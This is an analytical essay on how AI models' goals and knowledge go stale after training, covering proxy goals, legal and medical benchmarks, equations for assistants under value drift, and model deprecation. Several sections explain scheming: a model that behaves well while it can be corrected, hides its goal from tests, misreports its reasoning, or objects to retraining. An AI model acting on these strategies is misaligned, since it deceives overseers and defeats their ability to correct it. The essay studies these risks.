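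The software assistant could save effort in the same way. Checking a package might take several searches, but recalling a familiar name takes none. While reputable packages were secure, the shortcut did not reduce the assistant's reward, and developers who also rewarded quick answers would have encouraged it. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues see a drawback in penalizing computation time during training. The penalty may discourage a model from becoming a planner, but it pushes any planner that does arise towards proxies.

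Brevity can instead favour a goal that points to information in the model's surroundings, because the model doesn't have to store that information. "Whatever the advisories list as safe" is much shorter than a list of several thousand package names. The model does need a concept of the objective before it can point to it. Language models learn from ordinary text what people mean by security, long before anyone trains them to recommend packages, whereas a game-playing agent that starts from nothing has no such concept. Nobody has measured which pressure is stronger in a large language model, and Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis of these learning dynamics speculative.

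### Sugar, contraception and natural selection

Humans are the usual example of agents who know that a proxy has stopped working and pursue it anyway. Rational Animations, which makes educational videos, illustrates this with food and sex. In the Palaeolithic, sweet berries and fatty meat supplied scarce energy, and more sex meant more chances to pass on genes, so natural selection favoured people who wanted both. People now have abundant food and contraception. They still crave sweet things, which no longer help them survive and can harm them, and they still want sex, which leads to children much less often. Learning why they have these desires doesn't remove them. Carlsmith observes that people who understand how selection works don't generally set out to maximize their genetic fitness.

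Hubinger and colleagues use the same analogy, with the decision not to have children as their example. They don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny, but they offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can exist.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* rejects the analogy altogether. It argues that every brain starts afresh and learns throughout its life. At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, while evolution adjusts the genes slightly once a generation. Ancient and modern people are therefore separate systems that learned from different data, so the difference between them isn't a case of one system being trained in the Stone Age and then misbehaving in the twenty-first century. The essay concludes that human evolution gives no reason to expect extreme misgeneralization from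 AI models.

Developers can also train a model to pursue a goal it has already learned about, which evolution could not do with the goal of spreading genes. Early humans could see and taste food, but nothing they perceived would have let them infer that genes existed, so a desire to spread their genes would have required an inborn model of genetics. Selective breeding may be a closer parallel to training, since breeders choose animals for the traits they want and can stop if something goes wrong. Even so, bred behaviour can outlast its use, as when a sheepdog that lives in a city tries to herd children.

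Some critics object to the style of argument more than to its details. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by the company Mechanize, replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book predicts that advanced AI will kill everyone. It criticizes them for relying on an analogy with evolution, illustrated by ice cream and peacocks' tails, instead of presenting a theory that data could refute.

Defenders of the analogy accept many of the differences. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between invented characters, one speaker grants that natural selection differs from gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights that trains a neural network, but denies that this affects the lessons he draws. He needs a further argument for that denial. A better reply uses the critics' own claim that ancient and modern people want different things because they learned from different data. If that is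 true, what a system comes to want depends heavily on the details of its training, which shouldn't reassure developers because they can't collect training data from next year.

Temporal drift raises a narrower question than the one these writers dispute, and a single person illustrates it better than all of human history does. Someone can learn at forty that sugar is bad for her and still crave it. The objection about separate training runs doesn't apply, because she has the same brain before and after learning the fact. But her brain is also still learning, and each sweet mouthful reinforces the craving. Her closest counterpart is therefore an assistant still in training, whose reviewers keep rewarding popular packages, rather than a frozen model, which gets no such reinforcement.

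She may also give up sugar despite the craving, because she has other goals, such as staying healthy, that do respond to what she has learned. Carlsmith thinks a model will plausibly have a mixture of goals too. The human case shows that knowledge can leave a desire unchanged, but not how often this happens in language models.

### Does an instruction in words keep a goal current?

Developers and users tell language models what they want, whereas evolution gave humans no instruction to spread their genes. This difference may be the best reason to expect the models' goals to be fixed by description. When a user writes "keep this software secure", that is the description, and the assistant can interpret it using the rest of the conversation, including an advisory published that morning. Developers also train these models on a huge variety of requests. Relying on a list of trusted packages would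 earn no reward on requests about tax or cooking, but a general habit of following instructions would earn reward on every kind of request.

A failure of InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, provides some suggestive evidence. Ngo and colleagues mention that it competently answered questions its developers had not intended it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. They report a conjecture that this was goal misgeneralization and not a fault in the reward. On that reading, the model may have learned to follow instructions in general when the developers wanted it to follow only the harmless ones. This goal was too broad, but what the model tried to do still depended on what the user asked for.

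The argument against this is that instructions leave much unspecified. "Keep this software secure" doesn't explain how to judge security or which of a dozen image libraries to use. The assistant has to fill in the rest with habits from its training, and those habits can include an old proxy. It might then describe the goal correctly but apply it in an outdated way. For example, it might seem to have adopted the user's goal of security while in practice treating a library's good reputation as proof that it is secure.

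We also can't rely on the model to tell us what guided its choice. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which the prompt contained an obvious pattern, such as "A" being the correct answer to every earlier question. Language models gave wrong answers because they followed the pattern, then offered plausible reasons that didn't mention it. An assistant could similarly choose a package because of its name but say it chose the package for its security.

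Recent cases where a prompt contradicted a model's training offer some evidence. In the 2026 programming studies, new documentation and specific version constraints changed what models wrote, but a general instruction to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference. Gemini 3 rejected the date when a user supplied the evidence but accepted it when its own search tool supplied the evidence.

Models thus seem to change their behavior readily when a source they accept gives them specific information, and much less when they are only reminded of the general goal. This counts against the optimistic argument, which relies on the general goal to guide the model's behavior, but it isn't decisive because the reminder didn't say which versions were safe. The studies show that people can redirect a model when they know what has changed and write it into the prompt, but they don't show what a model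 does when it has to work out for itself what to do differently.

Language models probably follow descriptions for whatever the user spells out and fall back on learned features for choices that nobody mentions. If so, a stale proxy is more likely to persist in routine decisions, such as which image library to use, than in the stated purpose of a task.

### How models with different motives respond to drift

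A model could also keep up with change by tracking what the people who judge it want. Carlsmith compares models to engineers at a company that makes widgets. One wants good performance reviews, and another is attached to a particular design that happens to be close to what the company wants. When the company changes its requirements, the first engineer learns what reviewers now want and supplies it, while the second keeps building the old design.

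The table applies his classification to the software assistant in a hypothetical case where the assistant knows attackers have compromised a popular package. The entries are inferences from his definitions, not experimental results.

| Type of model | While people can reward or correct it | Once they no longer can | Reason to hide its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Pursues what training rewarded, here security | The same | None |
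| Training-gamer that values reward itself | Follows the reviewers' current standard | Depends on which kind of reward it values | Yes, where honesty would cost it reward |
| Schemer | Follows the current standard as a means to power | Pursues its own goal | Yes |
| Misgeneralized non-training-gamer | Recommends the popular package | The same | None that comes from its attitude to training |

Under drift, a training-gamer can look like the best behaved of the four. If reviewers adopt a stricter security standard, it has a reason to meet that standard the next day, without any change to its weights, whereas a training saint that learned the old standard exactly has no such reason.

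But a training-gamer also follows its reviewers' mistakes. If the reviewers haven't heard of the attack and still approve of the popular package, the assistant has a reason to recommend it even though it has read the warning. Its behaviour is then only as up to date as the reviewers' knowledge, which may be older than its own.

A model that behaves well to get reward will receive no more once its weights are frozen. Carlsmith distinguishes a model that cares about the reward it will actually get from one that cares about the reward it would get if someone selected its behaviour for evaluation. After freezing, the first has no reward to pursue, while the second would still try to meet a standard, though it might be that of the people who trained it rather than those who now use it.

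A schemer would behave well only until the threat of correction had passed. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that earns reward for reaching corner A of a small grid but whose goal is to reach corner B. It knows it will have five attempts and that training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B at once, training replaces its goal and it reaches B only once, whereas going to A twice leaves it free to go to B three times. A model whose weights have been frozen is in a similar position to the robot after its second attempt, but developers could still retrain it, replace it or switch it off, and a schemer would have to take this into account.

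The misgeneralized non-training-gamer has no link to current standards, but its attitude to training gives it no motive to hide what it is doing. Carlsmith considers a research model that learned to follow its curiosity even where this is dishonest or harmful. If the model cares only about the present episode, it will follow its curiosity in a test even when it knows that it will lose reward. He concludes that mundane tests should work reasonably well on models of this kind, provided that people think of the right tests and run them.

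### Is an open failure easier to find and correct?

That proviso matters a great deal when the failure comes from drift. Let n be the number of tests that involve a compromised package with a good reputation. Let h be the chance that the model reveals its goal in such a test, and g the chance that a reviewer recognizes the bad recommendation. If the tests are independent, the chance of catching the model at least once is

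1 − (1 − hg)ⁿ.

Suppose, for illustration, that n is 2 and g is 0.5. A model that hides nothing has h = 1, and the testers catch it with probability 0.75. A schemer that reveals itself in one such test out of twenty has h = 0.05, and they catch it with probability of about 0.05. So when relevant tests exist, openness makes a model much easier to catch. But if no reputable package had been compromised when the developers wrote the tests, and they didn't invent such a case, n is 0 and both models pass, whatever the values of g and h.

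After the attack, the assistant's openness makes the problem easier to detect, even if no one designs a test for it. The assistant makes the same recommendation to every user who asks, and any user who has read the advisory can report it. A schemer, by contrast, could recommend the safe package until the stakes were high enough to justify the risk of discovery.

Correction should be easier too. The assistant doesn't behave better when it suspects developers are watching, so they can reproduce the error, train against it and check the result on packages that weren't in the new training data. However, even a model that doesn't scheme might object to retraining just because it wanted its favourite packages to remain in use for years.

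Carlsmith warns that retraining a misgeneralized model in response to its bad behaviour may produce a schemer or a model that seeks reward. If the assistant came to understand that developers penalize it for recommending popular packages, and its goal extended beyond the current task, it would have a reason to recommend the alternative in tests and return to the old packages later. Carlsmith also warns that when a model already seeks reward, training it against misbehaviour that a test has exposed may teach it to misbehave only where it thinks nobody will find out.

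To scheme, an assistant with a stale proxy, like any model, would have to understand its training and care about what happens after the current task. Recent models may partly meet the first condition. Ngo and colleagues found that a March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 percent of a set of hard questions about topics such as its own architecture and training. The second condition is more doubtful, since a preference for familiar packages within one task gives the assistant no reason to care which packages a later version recommends.

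Even a model that met both conditions might not scheme. Carlsmith isn't convinced that gaming the training process is the obvious strategy for a model with long-term goals. He notes that many people have long-term goals and understand natural selection, yet don't try to have as many descendants as possible to preserve their values. Because a model might still scheme, developers have reason to check a corrected model for concealment as well as for the original error. Not retraining the model would avoid this risk, but the assistant would keep recommending the compromised packages.

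## What happens when norms and institutions change and the model does not?

A model also learns the standards and authorities of its time, and these change too. When the software assistant's customers came to expect traceable packages, this change in norms left the assistant with a stale target. Suppose the assistant had instead learned to recommend whatever a certain review board had certified, which was sound while the board employed good auditors. New management then dismisses the auditors and sells certificates to anyone who pays. Customers want the same thing as before, but certification is no longer a reliable guide to it, so the change in the institution has left the assistant with a stale proxy.

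After a rule is repealed, a model can have either a stale belief or a stale proxy goal. Suppose the legislature allows a component that a regulation used to forbid. Reading the new law should correct an assistant that aims to obey the law and has a stale belief about what it says, but probably won't correct one that learned to avoid the component itself.

### Superseded law

Legal changes work well for this kind of test because each has a date and an official text. The German study *Asking For An Old Friend* includes 115 questions whose answers depend on amendments made after November 2024. In one, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction notice in February 2025. Such an objection needed a handwritten signature until the end of 2024, but since then an email has been enough.

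The researchers put these questions to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data ended before the amendments. Answering from memory, GPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion 40 percent of the time and Claude 24 percent. Many of the questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored close to 50 percent. The researchers had chosen cases in which the old and new law lead to different results, so we would expect a model that applies the old law with some consistency to score below guessing. They told the models to decline if they lacked information. GPT-5.1 never declined, while Claude declined 22 times and was right on about 30 percent of the questions it answered.

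When a retrieval system supplied the version of the law in force on the date in the question, both models reached the right conclusion in 83 to 87 percent of cases. So most of these failures look like stale beliefs, since the models generally stopped applying the old rule once they had read the new one. Even then, their legal reasoning was fully correct only about half the time.

Letting the models search the web themselves helped much less. Claude rose to 63 percent and GPT-5.1 only to 47. One possible reason for the weak result is that searching was optional, and a model that treats its information as current has little reason to check for changes.

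Always applying the newest law would also be a mistake. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) describes the usual principle of non-retroactivity, under which the law in force at the time of the events governs the case. There are exceptions, such as when a newer provision fills a gap or protects someone's rights better. In another question from the German study, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful then, but would have been lawful from August of that year. Answering 113 questions of this kind from memory, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached the right conclusion in 50, 35 and 37 percent of cases, respectively. The newest law is therefore another proxy for the applicable law, and it can be wrong when the events predate the latest amendment.

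These figures depend on questions written by one Gemini model and grades given by another. Legal experts rejected more than half of the 697 questions the first model wrote. The grading model agreed well with a lawyer who independently marked 192 answers.

The evidence on overruled precedents is less direct. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tests whether models can identify overrulings, using 236 pairs of cases. On overrulings from 1882 to 1953, two of the weaker models scored below 2 percent. The difficulty came largely from old legal language and had nothing to do with a training cutoff. Still, giving a model the text of a change may not be enough to inform it, because a model can read the decision that overturned a precedent and not recognize that the precedent was overturned.

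### Superseded medical guidance

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* separates outdated answers from other errors, which the legal study doesn't do. Each of its 721 questions offers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two wrong but plausible ones, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 71 percent of the time, the outdated advice 15 percent, and the other two wrong answers a combined 3 percent. About 84 percent of its wrong choices were therefore the outdated advice, compared with a third if its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options. For Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller and less accurate model, the share was about 55 percent.

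The current guidelines in this test date from 2008 to 2026, so much of the old advice was already outdated at the models' cutoffs, as with the vulnerable library versions. Search did not reliably solve the problem. The two medical search systems the researchers tried changed accuracy by between −3 and +14 percent.

Search can even reintroduce an old rule. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes work by Ahmed and colleagues in which retrieving outdated documents led a model to abandon correct answers. Stating plainly when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models.

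### When an authority changes

American vaccine advice is a real case of two once interchangeable authorities diverging. From 1995 the American Academy of Pediatrics and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) worked together on a single childhood vaccine schedule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pediatricians urge Americans to stick with previous vaccine schedule despite CDC’s changes* (2026). In January 2026 the federal government cut the number of diseases on its routine schedule from 17 to 11. The Academy published its own schedule, covering 18.

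A model trained a few years earlier could have learned to give the CDC's schedule, the schedule most pediatricians endorse, or whichever schedule best protects children. Nearly every question in its training data would have had the same answer under all three goals. After the split, ordinary questions from parents had different answers depending on which goal the model had learned.

We don't have a test of how an older model handled the split, but a newer system reportedly failed in the opposite way. In September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers from official government sources. A journalist sent it 37 questions for CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* and asked how it chose between official pages that disagree. It said it prefers the agency that runs the programme, then the most recent official source.

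This rule usually works, because agencies update their pages when policy changes. In December 2025 the CDC dropped its recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine, but in March 2026 a federal judge paused that decision and restored the earlier recommendation, pending an appeal. The December page was still the newest. The journalist asked about the vaccine in three ways, and each time the chatbot followed that page without mentioning the court order.

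A model with a mid-2025 training cutoff and no access to search would probably have given the right answer, but only by luck, since its training data would not have included the decision or the court's order. Following the newest page is a good proxy for following the advice in force only while the agency that writes the pages has final authority over that advice.

### Changed norms are harder to observe

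No published study appears to test whether a model keeps applying a social norm after people have abandoned it. The nearest documented case is the answer key for NitiBench, a test of Thai legal knowledge whose correct answers came from the statutes of 2024. *NitiBench+* (2026) reports that 2.3 percent of the test's citations were out of date by 2026, including one to the provision on the minimum age for marriage, which Thailand's marriage equality act amended in 2025. A model that has learned the new provision can lose marks for using it. Developers who used the same key to assign rewards would train a new model toward a stale target.

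Law is also an imperfect record of norms, because it usually changes later than opinion does. A more direct test could use surveys. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that training on human feedback moved models' answers closer to the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated Americans. Researchers could use a similar comparison to match a model's answers to a year instead of a group. They could ask the model for advice on questions where public opinion moved after the cutoff, and see which year's opinion its answers resemble. They would then have to give the model the newer survey and check whether its advice changed, because otherwise they would again be measuring a stale belief.

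### A mathematical model of users and assistants

With so little data on norms, it is useful to work out what should happen under stated assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues simulate people who each have a personal AI assistant while the values that suit their society drift. They represent values as positions in a space with 60 axes by default. E is the position that currently works best in society, V is what the user values, and M is the assistant's model of what the user values. The simplest version, with one user and one assistant, is

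dV/dt = k(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M).

The user learns from experience and moves toward E at rate w. The assistant learns about the user at rate λ. It also influences the user, pulling V toward M with strength k (α in the paper). M is built from what the user valued in the past, so the pull is always toward those earlier values.

Let E move in a straight line at speed v. If the gaps settle, then V and M must also be moving at speed v. Setting dM/dt = v gives the gap between the user and the assistant:

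V − M = v/λ.

Setting dV/dt = v and substituting this gap gives v = −kv/λ + w(E − V), so the user's lag behind society is

E − V = (k + λ)v / (λw).

The assistant's own lag is the sum of the two. Without an assistant, k is 0 and the user's lag is v/w, so adding an assistant multiplies the user's lag by 1 + k/λ. A faster assistant increases the user's lag less, but any assistant with finite λ and k above 0 increases it.

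The paper's default values are v = 0.002, k = 0.1, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1. The table compares these defaults with a slower assistant. Its last two rows use the paper's formulas for how likely a user is to rely on the assistant, exp(−5 × gap²), and for how well a set of values serves in society, exp(−2 × lag²). The user acts on V, but the assistant carries out delegated tasks according to M, so the total is a weighted average of the two.

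| | No assistant | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between user and assistant | – | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| User's lag behind society | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Assistant's lag behind society | – | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Chance that the user relies on the assistant | – | 0.998 | 0.82 |
| Total utility (at most 1) | 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

The slower assistant cuts utility by half, yet the user still relies on it 82 percent of the time. The user judges the assistant by how well it matches their own values, and its influence has slowed the change in those values too. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

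### An assistant that never updates

If λ is 0, M stays where it was when learning stopped. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the system settles only for λ above 0, so what follows is an inference from their equations. The user is now pulled toward a fixed point with strength 0.1 and toward a moving one with strength 0.05. After a short initial period V moves at speed

wv / (k + w) = v/3,

a third of the environment's speed. Both gaps grow for as long as the drift lasts. If everything starts at the same point, after 1,000 steps society has moved by 2, the user by about 0.66 and the assistant not at all.

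This result depends heavily on the assumption that the assistant's influence stays constant. By then the user would rely on the assistant only about 11 percent of the time, but in the equations its pull remains at full strength. If the influence instead fell in proportion to use, the pull could never exceed about 0.019 per step, which would limit the user's lag to about 0.42. Once the user had moved far enough from the frozen assistant, it would lose its influence and the lag would shrink back toward 0.04.

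Users might not notice the gap if the model flattered them. Tomašev and colleagues add a term for sycophancy, which hides part of the gap. If sycophancy hid nine-tenths of the squared gap, the limit on the lag in the same calculation would rise from 0.42 to about 1.25.

A deployed assistant may also combine fixed weights with a memory that learns about its user. Tomašev and colleagues come close to this case in an extension where developers' values, C, permanently attract M. Writing c for the strength of that attraction,

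dM/dt = λ(V − M) + c(C − M).

They use it to show that different communities are drawn toward the same point. It also implies that, with λ and c both at 0.1 and the other defaults unchanged, if society's values drift, the user's values would move at half the speed and fall further behind indefinitely. A good memory of the user's current wishes would slow this but not stop it.

Straight-line drift makes these lags larger than they would be in the paper's simulations, where the environment moves 0.002 in a random direction at each step. After 10,000 steps it is typically about 0.2 from its starting point, whereas steady movement in one direction would have taken it 20 units away. So a frozen assistant falls much further behind when norms keep moving one way than when they change direction at random. The steps don't correspond to any particular length of time, so we can't convert these figures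 into years.

### Sudden changes in norms

Tomašev and colleagues also tested shocks by abruptly moving the best values by 0.8 and counting the steps until average utility returned to 90 percent of its earlier level. Recovery took longer the more influence the assistants had. It slowed sharply when assistants were both influential (k above 0.25) and slow to learn (λ below 0.1).

A further simulation applied a shock of 1.5 at step 30 and compared two populations up to step 150. With k at 0.1, people's values lagged badly at first and then recovered quickly. With k at 0.5, their values stayed far from the new optimum, and people kept using their assistants. The paper describes this second group as trapped.

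"Trapped" may be too strong a word, because the paper's stability result implies that the second group would eventually recover. With λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the slowest part of the adjustment shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 46 steps when k is 0.1 and every 128 steps when k is 0.5. The simulation stopped 120 steps after the shock, which is less than one such period for the second group. A long delay can still do great harm, and it would be longer if institutions adapted to what people value, because they would then slow down too.

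The researchers propose automatically reducing the assistant's influence and speeding up its learning when a user's values are far from those that best suit society. In their simulation, this released users after a shock. When they reduced only the influence, the assistant's outdated picture of the user later pulled the user partway back. The method requires measuring how far a user's values are from the best ones, which the researchers acknowledge would have to be approximated in practice.

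The assistant in this model also can't help its user. Its only information is what the user used to value, so the best possible k is 0. A real assistant could tell its user how conditions have changed, which would amount to raising w, and the benefit might exceed the harm from its influence. We can learn from the model that an influential assistant with old values slows adaptation, but not whether people with assistants adapt more slowly overall.

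### Nine centuries of changing values

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier attempt to study changing values using historical texts. The researchers assembled 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, legal documents and other writing from 1221 to 2022, almost all of it in English. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. These 18 models stand in for people of each period. To measure a model's values, the researchers asked it 5,104 questions and summarized the answers on 19 scales.

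They then set three tasks, in which an AI system learns from one century's stand-in after another.

- In *Follow*, the system has to match the values of the current century.
- In *Predict*, it has to get close to the values of later centuries as well.
- In *Coevolve*, it also influences the stand-ins, which train on its output, and the score depends on how closely their values match those of later centuries in the historical record.

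In one approach, the researchers retrained the system on each new century's preferences. In another, they extended the past trend and trained the system on the forecast preferences. They combined each approach with two standard training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first builds a separate model of what people prefer, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preferences directly. The table gives the best result for retraining and for a forecast two centuries ahead. Higher scores are better, but scores aren't comparable between tasks.

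| Task | RLHF, retrained | RLHF, forecast | DPO, retrained | DPO, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 4.28 | 6.75 | 7.03 | 6.68 |
| Predict | 23.25 | 29.49 | 31.68 | 30.07 |
| Coevolve | 38.65 | failed | 36.65 | 38.96 |

Forecasting had no consistent advantage. Under DPO, plain retraining did better even on *Predict*, the task designed to reward foresight. Under RLHF, forecasting helped on two tasks, but on the third it damaged the system's ability to follow instructions so badly that the researchers couldn't score the result. A simpler forecast, one century ahead, never performed best.

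Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and found that their stand-ins reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. This is unsurprising because every stand-in, including the 13th-century version of Llama 3, began as a model trained on modern text. Each step in the tasks also covers a hundred years, whereas a deployed model is more likely to be two or three years out of date. Later work, such as Tomašev and colleagues' equations, has moved toward individual users and shorter periods. These equations build on a 2026 proposal by Kanwal and Tran to treat alignment partly as governing how AI systems affect people's changing preferences.

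### Should a model follow changing norms?

Both groups of researchers worry that a model with fixed values will preserve the errors of its time. Qiu and colleagues point to the abolition of slavery. Few people in a society that practises a great wrong recognize it, so a system trained on their judgments would learn to accept it. If millions of people then consulted the system, it could make the wrong harder to see. A randomized experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, cited by Tomašev and colleagues, suggests that this kind of influence is possible. People who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views toward those the model expressed.

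They also draw on two philosophers to discuss how a single person's values change. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what people care about in ways they could not have foreseen. An assistant that serves only someone's present values might steer her away from such experiences. Richard Pettigrew holds that a rational choice should give some weight to the values of one's past, present and future selves, but an assistant that learns only from past behaviour gives no weight to those of the future self.

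The argument against following changes in norms is that norms can also get worse. Tomašev and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. They define the best values as whatever suits the environment at the moment, so their model implies that people should adapt to every change in it. They give the erosion of human rights protections as a case where this would be wrong, and accept that attachment to older values might then protect people.

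Their equations can also illustrate how the lag protects people. Suppose hostility toward a minority shifts the prevailing norms by 0.8 for 20 steps and then passes. With w = 0.05, a person without an assistant moves about 0.51 toward the hostile norm in that time. With an assistant of strength 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the person moves about 0.16. The same lag slows people's adoption of good changes, because none of the parameters k, λ and w reflects whether a change is good or bad.

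*ProgressGym* has a similar problem. It says it makes no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but its *Predict* and *Coevolve* challenges reward models for values that resemble those of later centuries. A model that predicted a moral decline and adopted the worse values early would score well. The paper is right that merely following current values tends to entrench the status quo, but a forecast of what people will believe isn't evidence that they will be right.

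Manipulation makes it riskier still for a model to follow its users' changing values. Anyone who can change the users' opinions can also change the model's behavior, and the model may itself affect those opinions. Carroll and colleagues' Bob, who becomes a conspiracy theorist because of an AI system and then asks it for more, is an extreme case. According to Tomašev and colleagues, a 2025 study found GPT-4 more persuasive than human debaters 64 percent of the time when it had basic facts about the other person. Persuasion can also correct mistakes. In another study they cite, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent on average for at least two months. Whether a model should follow a change in opinion therefore depends on how the change happened, which a record of the new opinion doesn't show.

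There is a strong argument for models to follow changes in laws and official guidance. A legislature or a court has the authority to make the change, the change has a date, and people who object can appeal. The hepatitis B case shows that a model still has to check whether the newest document is in force. Social norms change without an official decision or date. A reasonable policy might require more evidence for a model to adopt a new norm than to report it, and still more if the norm removes a protection from someone. Even that policy depends on a moral judgment about which protections matter, and the developers' judgment is as likely as anyone's to be shaped by the time they live in.

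Developers who leave a model unchanged are still choosing which values it acts on. It will keep applying the norms that prevailed at its training cutoff, whether later changes are good or bad, and developers chose that date for technical and commercial reasons. Reducing the assistant's influence over its users would make it less able to entrench old values or spread new ones, but this works only for conversation. An assistant that books, buys and writes on someone's behalf has to act on some set of values, and if its user has changed her mind since the model last learned anything about her, it will act on her old ones.

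## What happens when a model stays in use unchanged for years?

Developers usually replace the best-known language models within about two years. They sell access through an *API*, an interface that other companies' programs use to send requests to a model, and they publish the dates when they shut down old versions. The table draws on Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retirements and Google's *Gemini deprecations*. Each model's time in use starts at its release date or at the date in its version name, which is usually close to the release date.

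| Model | Start | End of access | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | January 2027 (scheduled) | 30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 (earliest date) | 16 |
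| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | October 2026 (earliest date) | 16 |

These figures understate how far behind the world a model falls, because its training data ends well before its release. Google released a preview of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but the model's pre-training data ended in 2024. A model with the same delay would be more than two years past its cutoff after 16 months in use.

Companies normally retire models for reasons other than staleness. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirement to the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out. If new releases slowed, these policies would keep old models in service longer, however much the world had changed.

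### Where old models remain

A developer's shutdown date applies only to the services it controls. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's cloud services set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a model can be retired on one platform and remain available on another. OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's official shutdown. Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Those models would still have their old training cutoffs.

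A developer can't retire a model with *open weights*, which anyone can download. The developer can publish a better version and advise people to switch, but downloaded copies will keep working as long as their owners want. CodeLlama's training ended before December 2023, and researchers could still run it for their 2026 study of library updates. A company that has built a product around such a model may have no reason to change it while customers seem satisfied.

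A device without an internet connection keeps the model it shipped with until someone replaces the device or updates it by hand. A hospital can usually install an update to its medical software, but someone must first establish that the changed model is still safe, whereas the old version has already passed that test. Healthcare and other high-risk industries have often avoided automatic retraining because a retrained model can get worse in unexpected ways, and someone is liable if it does.

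### A frozen model with live search

Many frozen models can look things up, which greatly reduces errors from stale beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of the familiar packages that are still safe become unsafe each year, and that users ask about all of them equally often. After five years, 41 percent are unsafe (1 − 0.9⁵), so a software assistant that relies on memory recommends an unsafe package 41 percent of the time. A copy with a search tool checks 80 percent of its recommendations and acts correctly on 95 percent of those checks. It avoids 76 percent of the errors, so it recommends an unsafe package about 10 percent of the time.

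After one year, the error rates would have been 10 percent without search and 2.4 percent with it. Search removes about three-quarters of the errors at any age, but both rates roughly quadruple between the first year and the fifth. The copy with search gets worse because its habits of checking are frozen too. A model trained when packages rarely went bad may have learned to check too seldom for a time when they often do. In the German legal study described earlier, GPT-5.1 benefited much less from optional web search than from receiving the right version of the law.

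The model also has to decide which search results to believe, and its sense of which sources are reliable dates from before its cutoff. A security site that was careful then may since have been sold to a company that promotes its own packages. If a search returns the site's latest article, the model may trust it because of the previous owners' work.

Search can also hide a proxy goal. An assistant that correctly reports this morning's news seems up to date, so its owner has less reason to replace it.

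### Simulated deployments of simpler systems

Before language models became widespread, most commercial AI systems were predictive models that estimated a single number or category. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) noted in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* that people commonly treated such a model as finished once it reached the required accuracy. They wanted to find out what happens to it afterwards.

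They assembled 32 datasets: the prices of 11 shares, flight delays at 15 American airports, patients' waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel. They used four kinds of model: ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large coefficients; random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees; and neural networks. They kept only combinations of dataset and model that worked well at the start, with an R² between 0.7 and 0.9, meaning the model explained 70 to 90 percent of the variation in the outcome. They also excluded datasets in which the outcome changed abruptly.

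To simulate a deployment, they picked a random date t₀, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from dT days later. They ran 20,000 such simulations, measuring each model's decline by

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the average squared error. A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled since training. The age dT could be at most half the length of the dataset, which for the Basel weather, recorded from 2010 to 2020, was about five years.

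Performance declined with age in 91 percent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Vela and colleagues describe several patterns.

- In gradual ageing, the error grew no faster than a straight line, and it sometimes shrank again for a while.
- In sudden ageing, a model performed well for a long time and then failed quickly. One neural network was accurate for about a year before its error shot up.
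- In some cases, the typical error stayed low while the spread of errors grew, so that a model could still look good on average as its individual predictions became less reliable.
- In others, the error rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, even where the original data had no visible seasons.

The 91 percent figure shows that ageing is common but not how serious it is, because the paper doesn't say how much error must rise to count as a decline. We can work out when a model becomes no better than always guessing the average. A model with an R² of 0.8 starts with a squared error equal to 20 percent of the outcome's variance, so if that variance stays the same, it reaches this point when E_rel is 5. Across the paper's range of starting R² values, this happens at E_rel values between 3.3 and 10.

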